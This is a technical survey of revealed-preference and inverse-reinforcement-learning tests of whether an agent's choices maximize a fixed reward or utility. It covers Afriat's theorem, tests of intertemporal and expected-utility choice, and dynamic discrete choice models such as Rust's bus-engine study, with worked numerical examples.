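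An experimenter usually can't choose the transitions freely. Amin and Singh therefore also study an algorithm that chooses from a list of possible environments, always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most rewards. They prove that it needs only slightly more environments than the best possible strategy. They tried this on mazes of 100 cells, in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. On average, the best single-maze method they tried got at least one cell's reward wrong by more than 5.

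*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for agents whose behavior is partly random in a known way. Its method first cycles through all the environments to roughly estimate the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the agent's behavior depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the estimated reward is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments there are. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

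### Which environments make a sharp test

Behavior in a new environment can refute the hypothesis only if it is inconsistent with every reward that fits the earlier behavior. A sharp test therefore needs an environment in which those rewards agree on what the agent will do. An observer who wants to learn the reward looks for an environment in which they disagree. After the mouse has pulled b in boxes 1 and 2, every reward that makes both choices strictly optimal predicts b in box 3, so box 3 is a sharp test. If the mouse has only been in box 1, its behavior in box 3 can't refute the hypothesis.

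We can measure this difference with *uninformativeness*, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Each policy in the new environment has a largest possible loss under the rewards that fit the earlier data, and the uninformativeness is the smallest of these losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only the choice in box 1 is known, either lever could be worth 1 more than the other in box 3. The safest policy is then to toss a coin, which could lose up to 1/2. Once the mouse has also pulled b in box 2, pulling b in box 3 is certain to lose nothing, so the uninformativeness falls from 1/2 to zero.

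*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that choose partly at random. It defines two environments as *generalizing* to a third if every reward that fits the agent's behavior in the first two leads to an optimal policy in the third. The paper proves that this happens exactly when observing the agent in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. The third environment is then ideal for testing the hypothesis, because the agent's behavior in the first two already determines what it must do there.

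The observer can make such predictions without knowing the whole reward. One of their examples is a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The firm can't influence its productivity, so adding a bonus for productive years to its reward wouldn't change its decisions. They prove that no number of environments can identify a reward if the state includes a variable like this, whose next value depends only on its present one. Two versions of the model, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, were still enough to predict the firm's behavior with shocks of size 0.6.

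How much two environments can test also depends on the number of actions. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and in every case the two policies identified the reward up to a constant. Each state has five action probabilities that add up to 1, so four are free. Two policies together therefore have 2 · 18 · 4 = 144 free numbers. A reward has 18 · 5 = 90 numbers, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change behavior, so only 89 affect the policies. If a single reward produced both policies, the 144 numbers must satisfy 144 − 89 = 55 equations. One policy has only 72 free numbers, and some reward can produce it whatever their values.

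If an agent always picks the best action, its choices between nearly equal options give the most precise information about its reward. Take an agent in a maze with a discount factor of 0.8 and two rewarding cases where it can stay, worth 10 and 1 per step. When the better cell is ten steps farther away than the other, going there is worth 10 · 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 times as much, so the agent goes there. When it is eleven steps farther, the ratio falls to about 0.86, and the agent goes to the nearer cell. An observer who sees both choices knows that the nearer cell is worth between 8.6 and 10.7 percent of the better one. In a maze where the better cell is only five steps farther, the agent must then go to it. If it doesn't, no fixed reward explains all three choices.

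Adding a demonstrator in the same environment may not rule out any more rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues show that a new demonstrator is certain to rule out more if it visits state-action pairs the others didn't and its stated shortfall from the best return is small compared with the time it spends on those pairs. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered ten state-action pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of its discounted time on others, a shortfall below 0.02 is small enough, with rewards scaled to add up to 1.

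### When the reward changes too

If each environment may have its own reward, an indicator reward explains the policy in each, so no policy can fail the test. The argument therefore depends entirely on the assumption of a shared reward, and there are often good reasons to doubt it. For example, a mouse may come to like a room because of the lever that opened it, or may be hungrier by the time it gets to box 3.

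The linear program can show how large a change would be needed. If every reward may differ from its common value by up to δ in each box, the mouse's three choices can all be strict, each better than the alternative by as much as 11δ. For example, suppose pulling b is worth 9δ less than pulling a on average across the boxes, and the two rooms are worth the same. In each of the first two boxes, the rewards for lever b and the room behind it are raised by δ, and the other two are lowered by δ. The room behind b is then worth 2δ more per step than the other room, or 18δ more in total. The levers shift by another 2δ, so pulling b is better by 18δ + 2δ − 9δ = 11δ. Small changes in the room rewards have a large effect because the mouse stays in the room forever. If only the lever rewards may change, the margin is at most 2δ.

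*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) allows the reward to change between tasks. It splits the reward into a fixed part that belongs to the person and a part that belongs to the task and is known to the observer. For example, a driver may care about courtesy to pedestrians on every trip, while the reward for parallel parking applies only when there is a car to park. The driver maximizes the sum of the two, and only the fixed part has to explain behavior across tasks.

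Adding a known task reward also rules out the explanation that the agent is indifferent to everything. Suppose the experimenter adds a food pellet for pulling a in box 3, and the mouse pulls b. On another day the pellet is for pulling b, and the mouse pulls a. If the pellet is worth p, these choices maximize reward only if r(b) ≥ r(a) + p and r(a) ≥ r(b) + p, which add up to 0 ≥ 2p. If p is positive and adds to the mouse's other rewards, no fixed reward satisfies this, even with ties. A mouse with no preferences between levers or rooms would have pulled the lever that gave the pellet on both days.

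Amin and colleagues also study a learner that has no control over the tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and if the proposal is worse for the person than the best policy by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows what they would have done. The learner uses each correction to narrow the region of possible rewards. If the fixed part consists of d numbers between −1 and 1, they prove that the learner needs at most 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε) corrections, whatever tasks come up. For two numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 48. This guarantee for the learner is also a testable restriction, because a 49th correction would prove that no fixed part within those bounds explains the person's choices. The linear program would find the contradiction by then at the latest, provided that it also required each corrected proposal to be worse than the person's policy by more than ε.

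The assumption is even stronger if the observations come from different agents. Rolland and colleagues describe their data as coming from several experts with the same reward, but note that a single expert whose environment changes over time would work equally well. With a single agent, the experimenter can also put the mouse back in box 1 after box 3. If it now pulls a, its reward has probably drifted, or it was indifferent all along. If it pulls b again, drift is less likely, though its reward may still depend on which box it is in.

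## Afriat's theorem and tests of choice over time

A shopper who faces new prices every week is much like a mouse that faces new boxes. The prices change what the shopper can get, but economists assume that they don't change what the shopper wants. Economists have used this assumption since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed testing utility theory using only prices and purchases.

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the bundle bought is *revealed preferred* to the other. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, two different bundles cannot each be revealed preferred to the other. Suppose the first good costs $1 per unit and the second costs $2, and a shopper buys the bundle (1, 2), one unit of the first and two of the second. It costs $5, and the bundle (2, 1) would have cost $4. When the prices are swapped, the same shopper buys (2, 1) for $5, though (1, 2) would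 have cost $4. These purchases violate the axiom, and if more of each good is better, no utility function fits both.

The weak axiom misses longer cycles:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | A cheaper bundle | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 8 | (2, 0, 1) | 4 |
| (2, 1, 4) | (2, 0, 1) | 8 | (1, 2, 0) | 4 |
| (4, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | 8 | (0, 1, 2) | 4 |

At each set of prices the remaining bundle costs 9, so no two bundles are revealed preferred to each other, but the three together form a cycle. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 forbids cycles of any length. He showed that if a shopper's purchases at all possible prices satisfy the axiom, the shopper is maximizing a utility function. Sydney Afriat solved the problem for a finite list of purchases in 1967.

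### Afriat's theorem

Write p_t for the prices at purchase t, x_t for the bundle bought, and p_t · x for what a bundle x would have cost. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids any cycle of purchases in which each bundle cost at least as much as the next one would have, with at least one costing strictly more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state Afriat's theorem as the equivalence of four conditions:

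- The purchases fit some preference that is never satiated, meaning that close to any bundle there is always a better one.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t · p_t · (x_s − x_t) for all purchases s and t.
- The purchases fit a continuous, concave utility function that strictly increases with every good.

The inequalities in the third condition are the *Afriat inequalities*. We can read u_t as the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λ_t as the utility of an extra dollar at that time. Each inequality then means that switching to another bundle would have raised the shopper's utility by no more than the utility of the extra money it cost. For the shopper who bought (1, 2) and then (2, 1), the inequalities are u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁. They add up to 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is false because both λs are positive. So the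 two purchases, weighted equally, are a refutation certificate.

The first condition excludes constant utility, which would fit any purchases, just as a reward of zero fits any policy. Economists usually exclude constant utility by assuming that more is better.

It is easy to see that a utility maximizer satisfies GARP, since utility cannot rise all the way around a cycle. The hard step is to get from GARP to the numbers. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a short argument for the case without ties, where no two of the bundles bought ever cost exactly the same at the time of a purchase:

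1. There must be a purchase t at which every other bundle on the list would have cost more. Otherwise we could move from each purchase to one whose bundle was cheaper at the time, and since the list is finite, we would eventually complete a cycle.
2. Set this purchase aside. The remaining purchases also satisfy GARP, so we can find their numbers by the same method, starting from a single purchase and adding the others one at a time.
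3. Choose u_t low enough to satisfy the inequalities that limit it from above.
4. Choose λ_t high enough to satisfy the inequalities in which purchase t limits the others. This works because every p_t · (x_s − x_t) is positive.

With ties, some of these cost differences are zero, so raising λ_t doesn't help. *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) covers the general case.

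Once we have the numbers u_t and λ_t, the utility of any bundle x is the smallest of u_t + λ_t · p_t · (x − x_t) over all observations t. This function is concave because it is the minimum of linear functions. Requiring diminishing returns therefore doesn't make the test stricter, and if an unsatiated shopper's true utility isn't concave, no finite list of purchases at fixed prices can reveal that. Polisson and Renou, in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, call this one of the more curious features of the result and offer a simple proof that helps explain it.

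The test also takes little computation. Checking N purchases for forbidden cycles takes about N³ steps, and linear programming can find the numbers directly, if they exist.

Krishnamurthy applies the theorem to a machine, a radar that divides its time among several drones. The drones' maneuvers act as the prices of tracking them. Their operator varies the maneuvers, records how the radar reallocates its time, and checks the record against GARP. Krishnamurthy also studies how a radar could hide its utility by giving up a little performance. A radar that fails the test may therefore still have a utility to maximize.

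### From budgets to occupancies

We can translate the shopper's problem into a decision process almost term by term.

| Shopping | Decision process |
|---|---|
| Prices and income | Transition probabilities, discount factor and start state |
| Affordable bundles | Achievable occupancies |
| The bundle bought | The occupancy of the agent's policy |
| Utility | Expected return, which is linear in occupancy |
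| The same tastes at all prices | The same reward in all environments |

A GARP cycle can occur in the corridor example. Suppose the robot delivers parcels before the building work, but goes to the dock and waits afterwards. Both occupancies are achievable before and after the work, so if the robot strictly preferred what it chose each time, no utility function of any kind can explain both choices.

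The translation fails at the assumption that more is better. Occupancies always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so no policy can increase one without reducing another. The assumption therefore can't exclude a reward of zero, and evidence of a strict preference has to come from elsewhere, such as a fee the agent was willing to pay.

The other difference is that the utility must be linear, which makes the hypothesis much stricter than GARP. Suppose the shopper instead buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the chosen bundle costs 4 and the other would have cost 5. The purchases therefore reveal no preference between the two bundles, so they satisfy GARP. A concave utility fits them, such as the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods.

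Now suppose utility is linear, with r₁ per unit of the first good and r₂ per unit of the second. At prices (1, 2) the shopper could have bought four units of the first good, so 2r₁ + r₂ must be at least 4r₁, which means r₂ ≥ 2r₁. At prices (2, 1) the shopper could have bought four units of the second good, so r₁ ≥ 2r₂. Both inequalities can hold only if neither r₁ nor r₂ is positive. A shopper with a linear utility spends everything on whichever good gives more utility per dollar, and buys a mixture only if the goods tie. Under a Markov reward, mixing is likewise optimal only when the options tie.

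GARP tests for cycles in which the option rejected at one step is the option chosen at the next. If the utility is linear, a refutation only requires that a weighted sum of the rejected options equal the same weighted sum of the chosen ones. Every GARP cycle among occupancies is therefore a refutation certificate with equal weights, but many certificates, such as the one for the mouse in the three boxes, contain no cycle.

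Concavity is also no longer guaranteed when the options are not bundles at fixed prices. Krishnamurthy describes an extension of Afriat's theorem by Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli to budgets with curved or kinked boundaries. GARP is still necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility to explain the choices, but it no longer guarantees a concave one. Achievable occupancies form a solid with many faces, so requiring concavity can rule out behavior that GARP allows, and requiring linearity rules out more.

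### Linear utility and lotteries

If we multiply an agent's occupancies by 1 − γ, they add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Choosing a policy is then choosing a lottery whose prizes are state-action pairs, and a Markov reward is a utility for those prizes. Maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing expected utility, so economists' tests of expected utility apply directly.

For example, someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The four lotteries are all different, so there is no cycle. But suppose this person faces the first choice once and the second choice four times. On average, the chosen options then pay $3,000 once, $4,000 0.8 times and nothing 3.2 times. The rejected options have the same averages. Any expected utility function would therefore give the two sets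 of options the same total value, so none can strictly favor the chosen option in both choices. Maurice Allais used choices like these to criticize expected utility. They violate independence, one of the four classical axioms for preferences between lotteries.

Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, describes such failures by what the chooser loses. If choices are inconsistent with expected utility, there are probabilities for the different choice problems under which the chooser's plan is dominated before the problem is known. In the example, suppose the person would still take the $4,000 gamble in the second problem if its chance fell to 19 percent. Let the first problem come up with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5. The person's plan then gives a 20 percent chance of $3,000 and a 15.2 percent chance of $4,000.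 The rejected options give the same chance of $3,000 and a 16 percent chance of $4,000. Anyone who likes more money should prefer the rejected options, so indifference can't explain these choices.

The theory of linear utility is older than this result. Peter Fishburn's *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975) connects expected utility to theorems about when a flat boundary can separate two sets. Refutation certificates come from the same theorems. Stephen Clark's *Revealed preference and linear utility* (1993) examines "linear" axioms of revealed preference and how they relate to independence. It also covers lexicographic linear utility, which suits agents who put safety before everything else.

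People may violate other parts of the hypothesis more than they violate linearity. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which, for the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from consistent ordering or from preferring better odds.

### A lifetime of saving

The tests so far treat each choice as separate. In real markets, what a person spends today depends on what they saved last year and what they expect next year, so a whole lifetime is one choice from one budget. An observer who allows any utility function over lifetimes can never refute utility maximization, because there is only one choice to explain.

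We might expect some structure over time to help. Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, studies a well-known class of preferences named after David Kreps and Evan Porteus, in which the value of a situation is

V = W(consumption now, expected value of what comes next)

The function W is the same at every date, increases in both arguments and is strictly concave. The past doesn't matter, and the person never regrets an earlier plan. A Markov reward is the special case in which W is the reward plus γ times the future value.

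Kubler proves that without uncertainty, these preferences put no restrictions on what someone spends or saves. The observer may know every price, income and purchase over the person's lifetime, and some W will still fit. (He assumes only that the person stays within budget, always consumes something, and can't make riskless profits.)

The shopper from the beginning shows how this is possible. Suppose the purchases of (1, 2) and (2, 1) at a cost of 5 took place on Monday and Tuesday of the same life. If the value of each day's shopping is added to the future value, the purchases are contradictory, because on both days the other bundle would have left a dollar to spend. But W allows a person's taste for the two goods to depend on the future value. Because that value is different on Monday and Tuesday, the purchases never require W to rank the two bundles twice under the same conditions. Kubler's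 proof uses this freedom by making extra consumption worth so little that it barely affects the inequalities, and then fitting W to the future values.

Many economists have looked for evidence of present bias, the tendency to favor immediate rewards in a way people later regret. Market choices alone cannot prove it, because Kreps–Porteus preferences, which exclude such regret by construction, can reproduce any sequence of market choices that a present-biased person makes. Kubler notes that experiments or people's use of commitment devices might prove it.

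With uncertainty, there is an exception when two situations have the same future. For example, the last period of someone's life might have two equally likely states, with one security that pays a dollar in the first state and a cheaper one that pays a dollar in the second. If the person buys more of the expensive security, and so consumes more in the first state, they have made a mistake, because swapping the two amounts would cost less and give the same expected utility. The expected utility is the same because no future follows either state, so W must value consumption the same way in both. If the person lives on after the last period the observer sees, the two states may lead to different futures, and the restriction disappears.

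Kubler then adds *weak separability*, which means that the ranking of today's bundles doesn't depend on the future. Purchases must then satisfy a slightly stronger version of the strong axiom, which also requires different prices to lead to different bundles. The Monday and Tuesday purchases fail it. This restriction applies only to choices between goods within a period, so testing it requires at least two goods. If the observer records only total spending, weak separability doesn't guarantee a test.

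Adding utilities over time, as a Markov reward does, also restricts savings, but an observer needs data on savings to detect this restriction. Kubler proves that if asset prices or people's holdings are unknown, purchases of goods fit weakly separable preferences exactly when they fit a discounted sum of utilities.

### Exponentially discounted utility

The standard economic model of saving is a discounted sum of utilities, where δ is the discount factor and x_t is the amount consumed at date t:

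U = u(x₀) + δ · u(x₁) + δ² · u(x₂) + …

This is a Markov reward that depends only on current consumption. In *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, Echenique, Imai and Saito find the exact condition for choices to fit this model when u is increasing and concave and δ is at most 1. Their data consist of one or more choices by the same person, each dividing a budget across dates at known prices. Prices are in today's money, so at 5 percent interest a dollar next year costs about 95 cents.

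Even one choice can refute the model, because the same u applies to consumption at both dates. Suppose a dollar today costs $1 and a dollar next year costs $1.10. A person takes $40 today and $60 next year, for $106. Taking $60 today and $40 next year would cost only $104 and would be at least as good for anyone who doesn't prefer to wait. So if a person takes more at the later date, the price for that date must be lower. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, finds that, with qualifications, larger quantities go with lower prices in all the main models of choice under risk, under uncertainty and over time.

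The full condition extends the rule to several choices. It applies to any list of quantities from the data in which each is paired with a smaller quantity, from the same choice or another one, and each choice supplies as many of the larger quantities as of the smaller ones. If the dates of the larger quantities add up to at least as much as the dates of the smaller ones, the product of the larger quantities' prices must not exceed the product of the smaller quantities' prices.

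For example, someone with $100 makes two choices:

| Choice | Price of a later dollar | Taken today | Taken later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or in two years | $0.95 | $43 | $60 |
| Today or in one year | $0.90 | $55 | $50 |

We can pair the $60 in two years with the smaller $50 in one year, and the $55 today with the smaller $43 today. Each choice supplies one larger and one smaller quantity. The dates of the larger quantities add up to 2 and those of the smaller ones to 1, so the larger quantities should have the lower product of prices. Their product is 0.95 · 1 = 0.95, but the product for the smaller quantities is 0.90 · 1 = 0.90, so the choices violate the condition.

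We can see what went wrong by adjusting both choices slightly. In the first, the person gives up a dollar in two years and gets 95 cents more today. In the second, the person gives up 90 cents today and gets a dollar more in one year. Together, these changes move a dollar from two years away, where the amount was $60, to one year away, where it was $50. They also add 95 cents to today's amount where it was $43 and take 90 cents from it where it was $55. If u is concave and δ is at most 1, both effects are improvements. So at least one of the adjustments was worth making, which means at least one of the original choices wasn't optimal.

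The rules for the pairs let an observer test the choices without knowing u or δ. Each choice appears equally often on both sides, so the value of an extra dollar in that choice cancels out. The larger quantities come later overall, so discounting can only make them less attractive, whatever δ is. Echenique and colleagues prove that the model implies nothing beyond these comparisons, so choices that pass all of them fit some u and δ. Taking logarithms turns the products of prices into sums, and theorems about linear inequalities then give the result, as they did for refutation certificates.

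Some refutations need two choices, each of which fits the model on its own. Suppose a dollar today and a dollar next year both cost $1, and someone takes $40 today and $60 next year. This fits the model only if δ is exactly 1, because any impatience would favor the earlier date. When a later dollar costs 90 cents, the same person takes $73 today and $30 next year. An impatient person might do this, but someone with δ = 1 would not, since $30 today and $73 next year would be just as good and cost $4.30 less. According to Echenique and colleagues, this combination of patient and impatient choices accounts for almost all failures of the model in the two experiments they examined.

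Weaker models apply the price rule to fewer sets of pairs. Each model in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| Model | When larger quantities must be cheaper | Fits the choices of $43 and $60, then $55 and $50? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate utility for each date | If both quantities in every pair have the same date | Yes |
| One utility, with any weight for each date | If every date appears equally often on both sides | Yes |
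| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with an extra factor for all dates after today | If the larger quantities' dates add up to at least as much, and both sides have the same number of dates after today | No |
| Exponential discounting | If the larger quantities' dates add up to at least as much | No |

If each date can have its own utility, a single choice always passes the test, because each utility has to fit only one quantity. GARP is an even weaker test. In the experiments that Echenique and colleagues analyze, the budgets are nested, so GARP can't be tested.

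The condition applies only to concave utilities, and here concavity matters even at fixed prices. Suppose u jumps by 1.1 at $50 and by 1 at each of $43, $55 and $60, and is flat in between. With δ = 0.99, the best choice is $43 and $60 in the first problem, and $55 and $50 in the second. These two choices refute discounted utility with diminishing returns, but the person may still be maximizing a Markov reward. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) develops tests for expected utility and related models without assuming concavity. The condition also covers only one good at each date, so it suits experiments with money better than surveys of household purchases.

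### Habits and anticipation

People's enjoyment of something today often depends on what they had yesterday or will have tomorrow. Someone may enjoy wine more today because they drank it yesterday, which economists model as habit formation, or because they look forward to drinking it tomorrow, which economists model as anticipation. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, prove that purchases, prices and interest rates over a finite period can't distinguish the two models, because any such data that fit one also fit the other.

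The proof regroups the terms of the sum. Suppose utility depends on consumption at two neighboring dates. With habits, the utility at date t is u(x_t, x_{t−1}), discounted by β^{t−1}, where β is the discount factor. We can move this term back to date t − 1 and call it anticipation, by setting

v(x_{t−1}, x_t) = β · u(x_t, x_{t−1})

At date t − 1 the discount is β^{t−2}, so the term contributes the same amount as before. The lifetime totals are therefore identical, and so are the best choices. At the ends of the observed period, the terms involve consumption the observer didn't see, and the observer can assume the same values for it in both models.

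For example, a painter who wants two shutters to match makes the same choices whether we count the pleasure of a match as habit, when the painter finishes the second shutter, or as anticipation, when the painter chooses the first color.

Both models can still fail together. Crawford and Polisson give the exact conditions as a set of inequalities that are linear once β is fixed, so an observer can check them by running a linear program for each of many values of β. The test assumes that people foresee future prices, can borrow and save freely, and add up utility over time. Without the last assumption, Kubler's result applies and the data again rule out nothing.

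An economist can separate habits from anticipation by assuming more about either. They might assume that past consumption can only lower today's utility, or represent habits as a stock that builds up over a person's whole history. Observing the person's consumption from the beginning would also help, because the economist could then no longer choose the earlier amounts to make the habit model fit.

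## Random choices and field data

The tests of shopping and saving treat every recorded choice as optimal, but field data often show different choices in the same state. Suppose two buses come into a garage with the same mileage, and the manager replaces the engine of one and sends the other back onto the road. If the state is the mileage, both actions must be equally good. In a large dataset, nearly every action appears in nearly every state, so nearly all actions would have to be equally good, and the reward would predict almost nothing.

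John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines gave economists a standard way to deal with this, in the field they now call *dynamic discrete choice*.

### Payoff shocks and the softmax

Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses and decided in each period whether to keep running a bus or replace its engine. The recorded state is the mileage since the last replacement. In Rust's model, the reward for action a is R(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a *payoff shock* that Zurcher sees before he decides but the observer never sees. A strange noise from the engine might be one. Zurcher follows a deterministic rule, but his choices look random to the observer because the rule depends on these shocks.

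The model assumes that each action gets a new, independent shock in every period and that the shocks don't affect the bus's next state. The shocks follow a Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution, a bell-like curve with an average of zero and a scale σ, also called the temperature. Economists chose this distribution largely because it gives a simple formula.

Let Q(s, a) be the Q-value before the shock. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). To find how often it chooses a given action, we can turn each total into a waiting time, exp(−(Q(s, a) + ε(a))/σ), so that the highest total has the shortest wait.

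1. If the shock is Gumbel, the waiting time behaves like the time until a radioactive atom decays. Its rate is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ).
2. When several atoms could decay, the chance that a given one goes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.
3. The probability of choosing action a in state s is therefore

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

The sum runs over all actions b. Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. With two actions and σ = 1, the agent takes the action with the higher Q-value 73 percent of the time if the gap is 1, and 88 percent of the time if the gap is 2. As σ shrinks to zero, the probability that the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value approaches 1.

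The race also gives the value of a state. The first decay among several atoms arrives at the sum of their rates, so the best total is on average σ times the logarithm of Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). This replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation:

V(s) = σ · log Σ exp( [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)] / σ )

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often get the same formulas by giving the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust show that this model and the payoff-shock model have identical choice probabilities, so an observer can't use those probabilities to determine which is right. A payoff shock can be part of a Markov reward if the state includes what Zurcher saw. A bonus for unpredictability isn't a Markov reward, because it depends on the agent's probabilities of choosing each action and not just on the action it takes.

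### One environment refutes nothing

The indicator reward explained every stationary deterministic policy. Random choices have a counterpart, which Rawat and Rust give for shocks of scale 1. Its general form is

R(s, a) = σ · log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is now the frequency that the observer recorded. To check it, suppose that every state has a value of zero. Then Q(s, a) is just σ · log π(a | s), and exp(Q(s, a)/σ) is π(a | s). These add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the values are indeed zero. The softmax then returns the recorded frequencies.

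We can try this on the original corridor, with γ = 1/2 and σ = 1. Suppose the robot goes left 80 percent of the time at the junction and 90 percent of the time at the dock.

| State and action | Frequency | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, left | 80% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Junction, right | 20% | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Dock, left | 90% | −0.11 | 2.89 |
| Dock, right | 10% | −2.30 | −0.30 |

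The first reward is the logarithm of each frequency. The calculation uses neither the transitions nor the discount factor, so the same reward values would fit the same frequencies in any other building.

The second reward fits equally well. It comes from the earlier formula for all rewards that rationalize a policy, with values of 2 at the junction and 4 at the dock. The penalty for each action is now −σ · log π(a | s). At the junction, left has a Q-value of −0.22 + 4/2 = 1.78 and right has −0.61 + 2/2 = 0.39. The difference is 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the robot goes left four times as often as right. At the dock, the Q-values are 3.89 and 1.70, and the difference is the logarithm of 9.

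The observer therefore learns more from random choices than from a deterministic policy, because the frequencies fix all the penalties and leave only the values free. The frequencies still can't refute the hypothesis, because for any nonzero frequencies, some reward reproduces them exactly. An action that the agent never takes would violate the hypothesis, since the softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, but the observer can't establish from a finite record that the agent never takes it.

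The two rewards predict different behavior after the builders' work. Both exits from the junction then lead to the dock, so the robot's choice depends only on the difference between the rewards for turning left and turning right. The first reward predicts that the robot will still go left 80 percent of the time, and the second predicts 60 percent.

### Failing to identify and failing to test

A reward is not *identified* if other rewards fit the same behavior. The hypothesis that an agent maximizes a Markov reward is not *testable* if every behavior the observer might have seen would fit some such reward.

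Economists concentrated on the first failure. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) cites Lemma 3.3 of Rust's 1994 survey of these models for the result that choices alone don't reveal the discount factor. The corridor is an example, since the first reward fits for every γ, including γ = 0, when the robot doesn't look ahead at all.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what must be assumed before choice probabilities determine the rewards. They note that Rust's proof covers a model without payoff shocks, so they need their own. Their Proposition 2, which they prove for two periods, fixes four things: the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, the present rewards of one reference action, and the values of that action in the next period. Exactly one set of rewards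 for the other actions then fits the choice probabilities. If we fix the four things differently, different rewards fit just as well.

Under the four assumptions, exactly one set of rewards fits any given choice probabilities. The assumptions are therefore enough to identify the rewards, but no choice probabilities can refute the model. In the corridor, suppose that going right earns nothing in either state. The frequencies in the table then imply that going left earns 0.69 at the junction and 2.89 at the dock. Had the frequencies been different, we would have found different rewards that fit them just as well. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption about the reference action is wrong, the model can fit perfectly and still mispredict what people do when their circumstances change.

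### Exclusion restrictions

To make the model testable, the observer has to assume that two of its rewards are equal. Abbring and Daljord study the case where an action earns the same reward in two states with different future prospects. One of their examples is a US insurance plan for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25 percent of the cost until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and beyond that they paid all of it, up to $5,726. Filling a prescription is presumably worth as much to a patient who has spent $2,400 as to one who has spent $1,000, and it costs both the same, but only the first is about to lose the discount. If that patient starts filling fewer prescriptions, he or she must be taking the future into account. Similarly, drivers in a loyalty program buy gasoline increasingly often as they approach one of the program's rewards, although a tank of gasoline is no more useful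 to them than before.

We can work a small version of the bus manager's problem by hand. Suppose there are three mileage bands and σ = 1. A bus that keeps running goes from low to middle, then from middle to high, where it stays. Replacing the engine puts the bus in the low band next period and costs the same in every band. The exclusion restriction is that running a bus earns the same in the low and middle bands.

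Let L(s) be the logarithm of the odds that the manager keeps a bus in band s running. According to the softmax, L(s) is the Q-value of running minus the Q-value of replacing. Replacing has the same Q-value in every band, because it costs the same and leads to the same place. When we subtract L(middle) from L(low), the value of replacing cancels, and so does the reward for running. Only the prospects remain:

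L(low) − L(middle) = γ · [V(middle) − V(high)]

The softmax also says that V(s) equals the Q-value of replacing minus log π(replace | s). Substituting this gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown:

L(low) − L(middle) = γ · [log π(replace | high) − log π(replace | middle)]

Here it is for two imaginary managers:

| Replacement rates (low, middle, high) | Left side | Bracket | γ required |
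|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 50% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 10%, 25%, 50% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.58 |

The first manager fits the model with a discount factor of 0.89. The second would need to care more about the next period than about this one, which the model doesn't allow. Buses in the low and middle bands earn the same, so the only reason to treat them differently is what happens next. The gap between the middle and high bands is too small to justify how differently the second manager treats them. Given these shocks, the second manager isn't maximizing any Markov reward that satisfies the restriction.

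The restriction may be false. Abbring and Daljord call it questionable for real buses because an older engine may well cost more to run. If we let the low and middle bands have different rewards, the second manager passes too.

In most models, the value of the reference action differs between states, which makes the equation for γ nonlinear. It can have several solutions, although Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, only finitely many lie below any bound less than 1. One of their examples has three states and two actions. The agent takes the first action 50, 49 and 10 percent of the time in the three states, and that action is assumed to earn the same reward in the first two. The second action always earns zero. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, so the reward isn't identified.

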